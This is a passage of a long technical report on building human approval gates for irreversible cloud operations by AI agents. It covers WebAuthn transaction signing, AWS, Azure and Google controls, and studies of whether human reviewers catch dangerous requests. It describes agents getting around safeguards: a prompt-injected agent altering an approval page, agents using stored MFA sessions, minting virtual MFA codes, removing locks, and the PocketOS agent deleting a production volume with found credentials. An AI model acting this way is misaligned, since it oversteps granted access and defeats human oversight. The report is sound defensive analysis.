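Neither standard guarantees that the operation will run only once. The CIBA request ID works once, but the access token it produces may work until it expires. In Fernandez and colleagues' sample response, the token lasts 120 seconds and comes with a refresh token, which a client can use to get more access tokens. The sample payment token in Lodderstedt and colleagues' specification lasts an hour. These lifetimes are only examples, but they show that an approval for one payment could be used to pay the merchant twice unless the payment server records which approvals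 have been used. Maya's platform needs to keep the same kind of record.

### What the key signs

WebAuthn is the standard that lets websites use security keys and passkeys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed its third version in August 2026. In W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the server starts a sign-in by producing a random challenge. The browser combines the challenge with the website's address, and the key signs a hash of the result together with some data of its own. The server then checks the signature with the public key it stored when the user registered. These keys resist phishing because the signature covers the website's address.

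A server can turn this sign-in into an approval by changing what goes into the challenge. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing*, a guide from the company that makes YubiKey security keys, replaces the random challenge with a hash of the document that the user is signing. The technology company Thales documents a version for transactions that keeps a random element:

challenge = SHA256(nonce | scheme | transaction-details)

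SHA256 is a common hash function, the vertical bars join the parts, and the scheme is a label for the method. The key handles this like any other challenge, so Thales's method works with every authenticator that follows the FIDO standards, which include WebAuthn. A cloud platform could therefore build action-bound approval with keys that people already own.

Few services seem to have done so. Delitz (2026) writes in *Passkey Signing* that in most deployments only the application's logs connect the signature to the document. If Maya's platform worked that way, her signature would show that she had authenticated at 12:03, and only the platform's log would connect it to orders-old. Someone who altered the log could make her signature appear to approve a different deletion.

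In Thales's method, the application can supply the text the user reads separately from the digest (a hash) that goes into the challenge, so a faulty application could show Maya one volume while she signs for another. It is safer for the platform to produce the text and the digest from the same saved record.

A WebAuthn signature also shows whether the key tested only for user presence or also verified the user. A presence test is usually a touch, and its result is just yes or no. User verification means the key also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or something similar. If the platform requires only presence, anyone who finds Maya's key plugged into her laptop can approve a deletion by touching it. Yubico recommends requiring verification for signing, and a platform should require it for deletions. But W3C notes that several people may know the same PIN or have fingerprints enrolled on the same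 device, so verification doesn't always identify one individual.

All of this assumes that the registered key is Maya's. W3C allows software-only authenticators, and an agent that registered one on Maya's account could sign its own approvals. The platform therefore needs to guard key registration as closely as it guards deletions. It can also request attestation, which is signed evidence of what kind of device created a key.

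### What arrived in 2026

IBM, Auth0 and Yubico combined several of these parts in a design for AI agents. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting co-wrote a description of it for Yubico's website ahead of a security conference in March 2026. Agents built on IBM's watsonx propose actions, and a policy engine lets routine ones proceed. For a high-risk action, Auth0, which provides sign-in services, sends the authorized decision maker a CIBA request with details of the action, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor. For the most serious actions, the decision maker approves by tapping a YubiKey.

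The design has the right parts, but Kaul's description doesn't fully support the claim that the tap ensures the authorization "cannot be replayed or remotely manipulated". A fresh challenge prevents someone from replaying an old signature. But the signature protects the amount and the vendor only if the challenge contains them, and Kaul doesn't say whether it does. If the tap only signs the decision maker in to Auth0, the link between the person and the $500,000 depends on Auth0's records and the token it issues.

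Yubico released version 5.8 of the YubiKey's firmware, its built-in software, on 21 July 2026. *Beyond the login*, a Yubico post for developers, suggests uses that include requiring a touch before an AI workflow alters the structure of a live database. An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the FIDO standards, reported that Yubico had shipped this kind of approval. That is misleading because the function that signs an action directly is only a preview.

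The firmware's support for CTAP 2.3 is a finished feature. CTAP is the protocol that computers and phones use to communicate with security keys, and the FIDO Alliance published version 2.3 in February 2026. Yubico's *CTAP 2.3* (2026) lists no change that lets a key sign an action. The listed changes include a Bluetooth option for signing in across devices and a reduction in the touch needed to reset a key from ten seconds to five.

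That function comes from a proposed addition to WebAuthn called previewSign. Yubico labels it "Preview only" in *5.8 Firmware Specifics* and expects it to change before the specification is final. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* warns, "Do not use this in production." Developers can try it through Yubico's software kits, but according to Delitz, no stable browser supported it as of September 2026. YubiKeys in the FIPS series, which meet a US government standard for cryptography, still run older firmware without it.

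| Component | Status | Use in approving one operation |
|---|---|---|
| WebAuthn Level 3 | Finished standard | The server can put the request's hash in the challenge |
| CTAP 2.3 | Finished standard, supported by YubiKey 5.8 | No function for signing an action |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Supported by YubiKey 5.8 | Online payments only |
| previewSign | Preview in YubiKey 5.8, absent from stable browsers | The key signs the request's hash directly |

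An ordinary WebAuthn signature covers the challenge, the website's address and the key's own data, so checking it requires software that supports WebAuthn. With previewSign, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives, so standard signature software can check the result. This would make it easier for an auditor to verify Maya's approval without the platform's help.

The simpler signature, though, doesn't include the website's address or show whether the user touched the key or entered a PIN. According to Delitz, the requirement for a touch or PIN is fixed when the signing key is created, and the attestation made at that time contains the evidence for it. The original proposal, *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024), listed signing with "possibly unattended" security keys as a use. Yubico's preview requires a touch for every signature, but someone who has only the signature can't tell that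 a person was there.

previewSign is less important for a human gate than its publicity suggests. The platform that checks Maya's approval also issued the challenge, so it can already use the WebAuthn method and get the extra information.

### The display problem

Most security keys have no screen, so Maya has to read the details of the deletion somewhere else before she touches the key. W3C's design leaves displaying them to the "client platform", which is the device the key is connected to and the browser on it. If Maya plugs the key into the laptop the agent is working on, the agent may be able to change what she sees.

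Suppose the agent can control Maya's browser and has picked up malicious instructions from a web page. It asks the platform to delete orders-live, then edits the approval page so that it names orders-old. Maya reads the page carefully and touches her key. The platform receives a valid signature from the right person for the request in its records and deletes orders-live. Maya can't detect the deception from the hash because she never sees the hash and couldn't interpret it if she did.

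Adding a screen to the key would not be enough, because in an ordinary WebAuthn request the key receives a hash and has no readable description of the deletion to display. W3C's example of an authenticator with its own display is a smartphone, but in the sign-in it describes, the phone shows the user's accounts and the website making the request. A screen like this would show Maya that her cloud provider was requesting a signature, which she already knew, but not what would be deleted.

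Approving on a phone can be safer if the platform sends the details directly to its own app on the phone. Altering a page on the agent's laptop then can't change what Maya reads. She can approve with the phone's fingerprint reader or by holding a security key against the phone. The security key keeps the private key in hardware separate from the phone.

Maya still has to trust the phone, which is a general-purpose computer that can pick up malware. The phone may also not be fully separate from the laptop where the agent runs. Some people mirror their phone's screen on their computer, and many passkeys sync between a person's devices, so a passkey created on Maya's phone may also be available on the laptop. WebAuthn marks credentials that can be synced, and a platform could refuse them for approvals.

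Dedicated signing devices, such as those cryptocurrency owners use to approve payments, have a small screen and run much less software than a phone. To protect a cloud deletion, such a device would have to receive the full details, display them and compute the hash itself. It would need software that could parse the cloud platform's requests, and WebAuthn has no standard field for sending it transaction details.

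A device with a screen doesn't necessarily show the operation being approved. Ledger makes signing devices for cryptocurrency, and Ledger's *Security Key* explains how to use one as a FIDO key, which protects sign-in to services such as GitHub. Ledger recommends this as a direct way to keep a human in the loop, but also states that agents can use a session the person has already opened. An agent in such a session could delete any number of volumes without the person approving any of the deletions on the device.

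For most companies, a phone app that gets the action's details directly from the platform is probably the best compromise. A hardware key used through the phone makes the private key harder to copy, but Maya still relies on the phone to show her what she is signing.

### What the signature proves

If the platform has followed all eight steps, Maya's signature is strong evidence that her key signed this request rather than a different one. It also shows that somebody touched the key and, where the platform required it, passed the PIN or fingerprint check.

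The evidence about time is slightly weaker because the signature contains no clock reading. The platform records when it created the nonce and when the signature arrived, so the key must have signed between those two moments. An outsider has to trust the platform's log for both times, unless the platform also gets a timestamp from an independent service. To let anyone check the approval later, the platform should log the saved record, the nonce and everything WebAuthn returned. According to Yubico's guide to signing, the signature alone isn't enough, because it covers the browser's data and the key's data as well as the hash.

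The signature doesn't prove that Maya understood the request. A key can detect only a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, even though W3C makes authenticators responsible for ensuring that nothing happens without user consent, which it defines as including "reading and understanding prompts". The article on the FIDO Alliance's website overstates the case by calling a touch proof "that a human consciously authorized that specific action". Somebody who taps a key while talking to a colleague produces the same signature as somebody who has spent ten minutes checking the volume. How often approvers notice a bad request has to be measured by experiment.

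This also weakens the claim of "non-repudiation", which Kaul describes as clear proof that a specific person authorized the action. Maya could agree that the signature came from her key but say that her screen had shown a different volume. To refute that, the platform would need evidence of what her screen showed, such as a record of what it sent to her phone.

### Why the executing platform has to check

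A developer can add an approval step to an agent much more easily than to a cloud platform. The sample code in Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* wraps a share-trading tool in a function that sends a CIBA request before the tool runs. Auth0 writes that even a compromised agent "can't execute sensitive actions without explicit human approval". That is true if the trading service itself refuses any order without the token from an approval. If the service also accepts some other credential, an agent that finds one can place the order without running the wrapper.

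The PocketOS agent would have bypassed a wrapper because it sent its own web request to Railway. The policy engine in the IBM design has the same limit, since it can escalate only the actions that pass through it.

In Auth0's sample, the agent's software writes the message to the approver, so an honest but mistaken agent would pass its mistake on to the person who is supposed to catch it. The PocketOS agent, for example, might well have asked someone to approve deleting a staging volume, even though Railway's own records could have shown that the volume held a production database. The platform should write the message from its own data and label anything the agent adds, such as its reason for the deletion, as the agent's claim.

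A company whose cloud provider offers no such check can build a gateway, a small service that holds the only credential able to delete volumes and uses it only after verifying a signature. Agents send deletion requests to the gateway. This can work well, but the company has to be sure that no other credential can delete a volume, including any left in a forgotten file.

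## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google enforce today

Building a gateway is a lot of work for a small company, and would be unnecessary if the cloud provider made the check itself. The three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all support a second factor, and each has at least one feature that lets a second person control access to a drastic operation. But they use "approval" and "authorization" to mean several quite different things.

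Suppose Maya, the engineer from the eight-step example, is working with an agent on her laptop. The agent mistakes the shop's live database for a leftover copy and asks the provider to delete it, using whatever credentials it can reach. A human gate would hold the request until Maya or a colleague approved that specific deletion.

### Amazon: one code for a whole session

In AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM), customers write policies that allow or deny particular operations. A policy can require the caller to have signed in with a second factor, which is called multi-factor authentication (MFA). AWS's *Secure API access with MFA* gives the example of a company that lets only a few trusted people shut down servers, and only after they have entered a code. AWS doesn't apply this condition to an operation unless the customer writes it into a policy.

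To set it up for Maya, an administrator registers a device that generates codes, such as an app on her phone, and adds the condition to the policy that lets her delete databases. Maya then asks AWS for temporary credentials, sending the device's ID and the code it displays. AWS checks the code and issues credentials that carry a record of the check. When a delete request arrives later, AWS looks for that record and does not ask for another code.

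According to AWS, these credentials last 12 hours by default, and the caller can choose any period from 15 minutes to 36 hours. If Maya types a code at 9 a.m., her agent can delete the live database at 4 p.m. and still satisfy the policy.

The agent could easily find the credentials. AWS's instructions suggest storing them in the laptop's environment variables, where other programs can read them, or in a file under a named profile. One reader commented below the instructions that the permanent access key was already on the same machine, and asked how the extra step made anything more secure. The permanent key alone no longer satisfies the policy, so a thief who copies it can't delete the database. But the extra step doesn't stop an agent that starts work after Maya has typed the code.

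A policy can also limit the age of the code. If an administrator adds this condition to the statement that allows database deletions, AWS accepts only a code from the past five minutes (300 seconds):

```
"Condition": {
  "Bool": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent": "true"},
  "NumericLessThan": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthAge": "300"}
}
```

This is a clear improvement, since the agent can no longer use a code from the morning. But the approval is still session-bound, even though the session is shorter. Maya may have typed the new code to delete an old test database, and for the next five minutes the agent can delete the live one, or ten others.

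The age limit doesn't help with roles. A role is a set of permissions that a user or program takes on temporarily, and companies often use roles to give staff access to several AWS accounts. AWS can demand a code when Maya takes on a role, but the credentials she gets back contain no record of the code, so AWS can't check for it at each request. In AWS's example, a user enters a code, takes on a role and can then perform any operation on a database table, including deleting it.

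AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, marks what Richard does in the role as "mfaAuthenticated: true". This means only that somebody entered a code before the session began, but an investigator could easily misread it as proof that Richard confirmed each action.

Hardware security keys don't work for this kind of access, because AWS's command-line tool doesn't support MFA with a FIDO key and the API accepts only codes. Maya can use a security key to sign in to AWS's website, where people tend to work, but the command line, where agents tend to work, has only the weaker protection of a code. She also has to type the code on the laptop, where the agent may be able to read it or ask her for it.

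Many employees can't use these codes. Large companies usually have staff sign in through a central identity system, and AWS calls them federated users. They can't register a device with AWS, and AWS can't detect whether the company's system required a second factor, so the company has to enforce that itself at sign-in.

Software can also satisfy the condition without a person. AWS warns that when one account trusts another, any identity in the trusted account that can create virtual MFA devices can construct an MFA claim. A virtual device is software that computes codes from a stored secret, so an agent with an administrator's permissions might be able to register one and generate its own codes. Permission to manage these devices therefore needs as much protection as permission to delete.

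An agent that runs on a server usually has a workload identity, which is an account for software rather than a person. Nobody is there to enter a code, so a policy that requires one blocks the agent's request, and the agent can't ask for an exception. A company that wants its agent to delete anything will therefore leave that requirement out of the agent's policy, which lets the agent delete without any check.

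### Amazon: one code for each request

MFA Delete, an optional S3 setting that protects old versions of objects, comes closer to requiring approval for each deletion. According to AWS's *Configuring MFA delete*, when the setting is on, every request to permanently delete a version or change the bucket's versioning must include a current six-digit code.

But the code doesn't identify the object. Anyone with a fresh code and the right credentials can use it to delete any version in the bucket. One request can name up to 1,000 objects, so a single code could authorize the deletion of 1,000 versions. As with Railway's command-line tool, the person holding the device sees only six digits.

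The danger is limited because hardly anyone has the right credentials. According to AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*, only the root user can permanently delete object versions while MFA delete is on. Every AWS account comes with a root user, which has full access to the account, and AWS generally advises customers not to use it for everyday work. An agent with any other identity can't delete the versions, even with an MFA code.

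MFA Delete therefore bans agents from deleting old versions. Companies often want that, and it would have been better than the arrangement at PocketOS. But when an agent has a good reason to delete them, it can't submit a request for a person to approve. Somebody has to sign in as root and delete the versions with a command, because AWS's web console doesn't offer the operation.

Few companies are likely to accept this for every bucket. Only the root user can turn MFA Delete on, again without the console. S3 also doesn't allow MFA Delete in a bucket that has lifecycle rules. This prevents an agent from accidentally deleting data by shortening an expiry rule, but a company that saves a new copy of a large file every night must store and pay for every copy until someone with root access removes the old ones by hand. MFA Delete covers only S3, so it doesn't protect Maya's database.

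### Amazon: a team that votes

AWS's Multi-party approval lets an administrator set up a team of approvers and attach it to a resource. When somebody requests a protected operation on that resource, AWS marks the request as pending and opens a session in a separate web portal, where the approvers read the details and vote. The operation runs only if the team approves it, even if the requester has permission to perform it. The approval is action-bound, and the service that carries out the operation enforces the vote, so an agent can't avoid it by sending its own web request.

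This is nearly everything Maya needs, but customers can't choose which operations to protect. In late May 2026, the fixed list in AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* contained seven operations across two services.

Four of the seven operations that an approval team can vote on are in AWS Backup and concern "logically air-gapped" vaults, which keep backups isolated from the customer's ordinary account. They are giving a recovery account access to a vault, revoking that access, attaching an approval team to a vault, and detaching one. The other three are in Payment Cryptography, a service for companies that process card payments. They are importing a root certificate, which determines whose encryption keys the service will trust, attaching an approval team, and detaching one.

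None of the seven deletes a database, a backup or an encryption key. Amazon designed the first integration for a different emergency, which AWS (2025) described as needing to reach backups from a clean account after an attacker has compromised the main one. The vote is meant to confirm that the person asking for the backups isn't the attacker.

AWS has added integrations slowly. The one for backup arrived in June 2025, and AWS (2026) announced the one for root certificates on 30 April 2026. Broader coverage is possible, since Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) covers administrative operations on the company's data platform, such as disabling multi-factor authentication.

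Amazon has been quicker to strengthen the vote itself. Approvers sign in through IAM Identity Center, the AWS service that manages staff accounts, and an administrator of that service could reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place. To address this, AWS (2026) added an emailed code in February. After reading the request and choosing how to vote, the approver receives a six-digit code at their registered address and has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. In May, AWS (2026) announced that the same check also applied to votes on air-gapped vaults.

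The emailed code makes impersonation harder, but it proves only that the voter can read the approver's mailbox. Many people now let agents sort their email, and an agent that could also use a browser signed in to the portal as Maya could vote for her. AWS could prevent this by requiring the approver to touch a security key when voting, with the request's hash in the challenge. Approvers can now use a security key to sign in to the portal, but the vote itself depends on the emailed code.

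AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes how administrators can run test approvals to find team members who no longer respond, for instance because they have left the company. Otherwise, a team with too few responsive members would discover the problem during an emergency.

Small companies may not be able to use the feature, because it requires both IAM Identity Center and AWS Organizations, a service for managing groups of accounts. AWS suggests that the feature may not suit a standalone account and does not recommend it for operations that must run immediately.

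### Microsoft: everyone except software

Since October 2025 Microsoft, unlike Amazon, has required people to sign in with multi-factor authentication before they create, update or delete Azure resources through a command-line tool, a deployment script or direct API calls. Read-only requests are exempt. Azure's control plane enforces the rule, so switching tools doesn't avoid it. People can use a hardware security key because Azure's command-line tool can open a browser for sign-in.

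If Maya's database were on Azure, she would touch her hardware key in the morning, and the command-line tool would save the resulting tokens on her laptop. When the agent ran a delete command that afternoon, the tool would attach a token showing that Maya had used a second factor, and Azure would accept it. Touching a hardware key is harder to fake than typing a code, but Maya would again do it only once, before anyone had proposed deleting a database.

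If the agent had its own account, Azure wouldn't require even that. Microsoft exempts workload identities from the rule for much the same reason that Railway exempted API tokens from its two-factor check.

Some teams had been running scripts under an employee's account, and these scripts fail when Azure requires a second factor because nobody is there to provide it. Microsoft advises these teams to move the scripts to workload identities. This is good advice, because a script shouldn't depend on an employee's password, but it moves automated work, including the work of agents, to accounts that are exempt from the second-factor requirement.

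Microsoft introduced the rule to stop people from taking over accounts with stolen passwords, and it does that. Two other Microsoft features are more relevant to deletions by agents.

The first is Resource Guard, which protects backups. A company links a Resource Guard to its backup vaults and puts the guard under the control of someone other than the backup administrator. Azure then refuses certain operations on those vaults unless the caller also holds a role on the Resource Guard. These operations always include turning off soft delete, which keeps deleted backups recoverable for a time, and removing the Resource Guard's protection. The company can add others, such as shortening a retention period or stopping backups and deleting the data.

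The list is well chosen, because several of these operations remove a means of recovery. An agent with full control of the vault still could not perform them alone. The Resource Guard's owner can keep it in a separate Azure subscription or directory, where someone who has taken over the vault's own cannot reach it.

However, the owner of the Resource Guard approves a role, not an individual operation. A backup administrator who needs to delete old data typically requests the role for a limited time. Until the role expires, the administrator, or an agent running with the administrator's credentials, can perform every operation it permits on every vault linked to that Resource Guard. Azure checks only that the caller has the role, not that a person granted it, so an agent given the role permanently can perform these operations without anyone's approval.

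The second feature is the resource lock. A "delete" lock prevents a resource in Azure from being deleted until someone removes the lock, and a "read-only" lock also blocks changes. Locks apply to everyone, including workload identities and the account's owner. A lock on Maya's database would have stopped the agent's first attempt.

A lock might not have stopped the second, because the Owner role includes permission to remove locks, and removing one takes a single request that nobody has to approve. An agent with that role could treat the lock as an obstacle to get around, as the PocketOS agent did with the wrong login details. Locks work much better if the company gives agents a narrower role, such as Contributor, which can delete most resources but can't remove locks.

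Locks also apply only to the control plane, so a delete lock on a storage account doesn't protect the files inside it.

### Google: permission for a period

Google's closest equivalent to a lock is the lien, which prevents anyone from shutting down a project until the lien is removed. As with Azure's locks, anyone with the right permission, including the project's owner, can remove a lien with an ordinary request. A lien protects only the project as a whole, so an agent that can't shut down the project may still be able to delete every database in it.

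A company can require human approval before a project is shut down by combining liens with Privileged Access Manager, Google's service for temporary permissions. It places a lien on each important project and makes sure nobody has standing permission to remove liens. Someone who needs to shut down a project then requests that permission through Privileged Access Manager and explains why. If an approver agrees, Google grants the permission for a set period and then withdraws it.

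As with Resource Guard, the approver grants a period of access. Suppose the company has set up the permission for a folder of twenty projects, and Maya's colleague gives the agent an hour to remove the lien on an abandoned one. During that hour, the agent can remove all twenty liens. The company can reduce the risk by defining the permission for each project separately and keeping the period short. If the temporary role covers only that one project and allows only removing its lien, the result is close to an action-bound approval, although only for shutting down projects.

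Google also lets companies name agent identities as approvers, so one agent can request access and another can grant it. The second agent may well catch some of the first one's mistakes, especially if it has different instructions and isn't trying to finish the task, but its review isn't human approval. The two agents may also make the same mistake if they run on the same model. A company that wants human approval has to keep software off the list of approvers and out of any group on that list.

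Google Cloud administrators can also make staff sign in again at regular intervals, with a security key if they choose, and Google can ask a person to re-authenticate before certain sensitive actions. A sign-in just before a drastic action is more useful than one from that morning because it shows that the person is still at the keyboard. But the sign-in doesn't describe the action, and agents with workload identities don't go through it.

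### Rules that single out agents

So far, each provider treats the agent on Maya's laptop as Maya because it uses her credentials. AWS has started to offer ways to tell the two apart.

AWS runs several managed MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. According to AWS, one of them can call more than 15,000 AWS operations on an agent's behalf. When an agent sends a request through one of these servers, AWS adds two labels, called context keys. One marks the request as coming through a managed MCP server, and the other identifies the server. A company can then write a policy that lets an employee delete files but refuses the same deletion when the request is marked as coming through a managed MCP server.

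The agent can't remove or forge the label, because AWS adds it after the request has left the laptop. Customers can also run their own MCP servers, but these don't add the label. The customer has to modify the server to tag its own sessions, and then trust that nobody has changed the server's code. AWS warns that an agent can avoid these policies by running an ordinary AWS command in a terminal, because a rule on one route to an operation doesn't cover the others.

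Small differences in the wording of such policies can change who they affect. Both of AWS's articles on the subject include a policy meant to confine agents' use of EKS, a service for running software in containers, to one particular MCP server. The first article's version refuses any request that doesn't carry that server's name, including requests that Maya types herself, which carry no server name. The second article's version adds a condition that limits the refusal to requests from managed MCP servers, so it doesn't block Maya's own requests.

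Companies that want to review what their agents did also need to check their logging settings. AWS classes the calls that its MCP servers make as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer has turned on data event logging.

AWS recommends different rules for different kinds of request, such as allowing agents to read freely, requiring approval for writes and denying deletes. Context keys can support the rules for reads and deletes. But an IAM policy can only allow or deny a request, not hold it until someone approves it, so a company that wants approval has to build that step itself.

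*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to identify agents that use the terminal. Steele, an independent engineer, published a demonstration program for Mac laptops, noting that AI had written all the code and that it had not been closely reviewed. Coding agents usually identify themselves to the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, sets a variable containing its session ID. Steele's program looks for such variables whenever something requests AWS credentials and passes what it finds to an identity service. A new AWS feature then attaches this information to the session and records it in CloudTrail, so the company can find out which agent deleted a storage bucket and in which conversation.

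An agent could normally defeat a check like this by imitating the program and giving a false answer. To prevent this, Steele uses a macOS 27 feature that lets the identity service verify that the answer came from an unmodified copy of the program. A company could also write policies that allow an action for Maya but refuse it for her agent. Steele calls the detection best-effort because a malicious agent could start a program without the telltale variables. The design is meant to improve record-keeping, and a company shouldn't rely on it to stop a determined agent.

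Amazon announced a more general approach on 1 December 2026 at its annual conference. Under "IAM for agents", every agent will have its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, which relies partly on another outlet's coverage of the keynote. AWS has not yet explained how this will fit with existing roles and policies. It says an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. That would prevent some abuses, but Maya is allowed to delete the live database, so an agent with the same access could too.

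At the same conference, Amazon presented AWS Greenlight as an alternative to having people check what agents do. It responds to the common complaint that agents defeat the purpose of automation if they constantly wait for people. Customers describe their rules in ordinary language, which Greenlight translates into mathematical logic to check the agent's actions. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that the service is available in preview.

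*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes a calculation that AWS chief executive Matt Garman used to support the idea. Garman said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. (The figure is closer to 37%, or 0.999^1,000, if the errors are independent.) This is a good argument against trusting an agent with every step, but a weaker one against human approval, since a human gate covers only the steps that nobody can undo. If two of the 1,000 steps are irreversible, and errors are no more likely there than elsewhere, the chance of an error in either is about 0.2%, and asking a human to approve both is not much of a burden.

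Greenlight can prove that an action complies with a rule, but not that the rule is right, a limit its marketing tends to obscure. If a company's rules protect databases but omit snapshots, Greenlight could prove that deleting the last snapshot is permitted. KBY Technologies makes a similar point about the word "deterministic", which describes how the rules are enforced, not whether they are good. Greenlight also automates part of the rule-writing by proposing rules based on company documents and agents' past actions. Those actions are a poor guide to a rare disaster, because an agent that has never deleted a backup leaves no example to learn from.

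### How the features compare

None of the nine features in the table below meets all the requirements of a human gate. Such a gate must hold one specified operation, whichever identity requested it, until a person approves it on a device that the agent can't operate. It must also cover the operations that destroy data, backups and keys.

Most of the approvals are session-bound. Amazon's and Microsoft's sign-in checks rely on an earlier code or touch, while Resource Guard and Privileged Access Manager grant a role that stays valid until it expires. Locks, context keys and MFA Delete mainly work as bans. Any of these controls could still have protected Maya's database if the company had set it up well and the agent's credentials didn't include a way around it. But when an agent has good reason to perform a banned operation, companies tend to give it a broader role.

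Amazon's Multi-party approval comes closest to out-of-band human approval for irreversible operations. It holds a request, shows the approvers the details and waits for their votes. It also requires a vote before anyone detaches the approval team, so the protection can't be removed that way without approval. Amazon would mainly need to extend it to operations such as deleting a database, deleting a snapshot and scheduling a key for destruction, and to replace the emailed code with a touch on a security key. Most of the necessary features exist, so the obstacle is probably more commercial than technical. Holding every customer's deletions for a vote would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. A provider could make the vote optional, as Amazon does for backup vaults, but the customers who most need it may not turn it on.

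| Feature | Operation covered | Session-bound or action-bound | Hardware security key usable | Applies to workload identities | Approver must be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: MFA condition in an IAM policy | Any that the customer's policy names | Session-bound | For browser sign-in, not for API access | Refuses them if the policy covers them | No separate approver |
| AWS: S3 MFA Delete | Deleting object versions, changing versioning | One code per request, not tied to its contents | No, codes only | Refuses them, since only root can act | No separate approver |
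| AWS: Multi-party approval | Seven operations on backup access and payment certificates | Action-bound | For portal sign-in; the vote uses an emailed code | Yes | Intended, but the code proves only access to a mailbox |
| AWS: context keys for managed MCP servers | Any that the customer's policy names | Neither; allows or refuses | Not applicable | Yes, on that route | No approver |
| Azure: mandatory MFA | Creating, updating and deleting resources | Session-bound | Yes | No | No separate approver |
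| Azure: Resource Guard | Selected operations on backup vaults | Session-bound | Yes, at sign-in | Yes | No, Azure checks only for the role |
| Azure: resource locks | Deleting or changing the locked resource | Neither; refuses until someone removes the lock | Not applicable | Yes | No approver |
| Google: liens with Privileged Access Manager | Shutting down a project | Session-bound | Yes, at sign-in | Yes | No, agent identities can approve |
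| Google: re-authentication | Certain sensitive actions by people | A fresh sign-in, not tied to the action's details | Yes | No | No separate approver |

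## Whether human approvers notice dangerous requests

Suppose Amazon extended its voting system to database deletions and required approvers to touch a security key. An agent then couldn't delete Maya's live database by itself, but it could still request the deletion, and Maya could approve it. How well the gate protects the shop depends on its detection rate, the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses.

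In 2026, several teams measured whether people notice dangerous requests, or something close to it, mostly for the prompts that agents show in their own windows. People often did badly. It is less clear how far those results apply to an approval gate that seldom sends requests.

### Anthropic's planted commands

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans would by default stop asking users to approve each action. Instead, a classifier (a model that labels actions as safe or dangerous) would decide what could run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment.

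A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was studying how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

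The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). With this many people, the margin of error on the testers' refusal rate is only about two percentage points either way.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116, and testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

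Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

For a gate that rarely prompts approvers, the 17% is the more important figure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue from earlier prompts can't be the main explanation.

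Part of the explanation may be that some testers noticed the danger but approved the command anyway because it would only have wiped a disposable test environment. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone is equally likely to miss one or whether a few careful people catch nearly all of them, which would matter to a company choosing approvers.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. These gaps make the exact comparison between people and software uncertain, but 13.6% is probably still a poor result.

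Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Most of the prompts are probably for routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness. Many of the users who rejected plans presumably wanted a different design and saw no danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users detect danger. It does show that Claude Code users will push back when the tool presents something worth discussing.

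Another comparison used sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally pick their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

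Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 13.6% unless people review such changes more carefully than ordinary prompts, which the experiment did not test.

### What developers do at work

Evidence from real projects is less dramatic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub and submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Pull requests are proposed code changes that somebody reviews before they become part of a project.

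These reviewers approved more pull requests as they gained experience, from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Over the same range, their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The agents may also have improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

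Two of the same researchers and a new co-author later reanalyzed the data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026). They found a gradual shift averaging 6.1 points, which is conventionally considered a small effect. They also found no consistent decline in any of four measures of the comments' language, including how varied the vocabulary was and how often it referred to specific pieces of code. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as informative as before. The evidence of rubber-stamping is therefore weaker than the first paper suggests.

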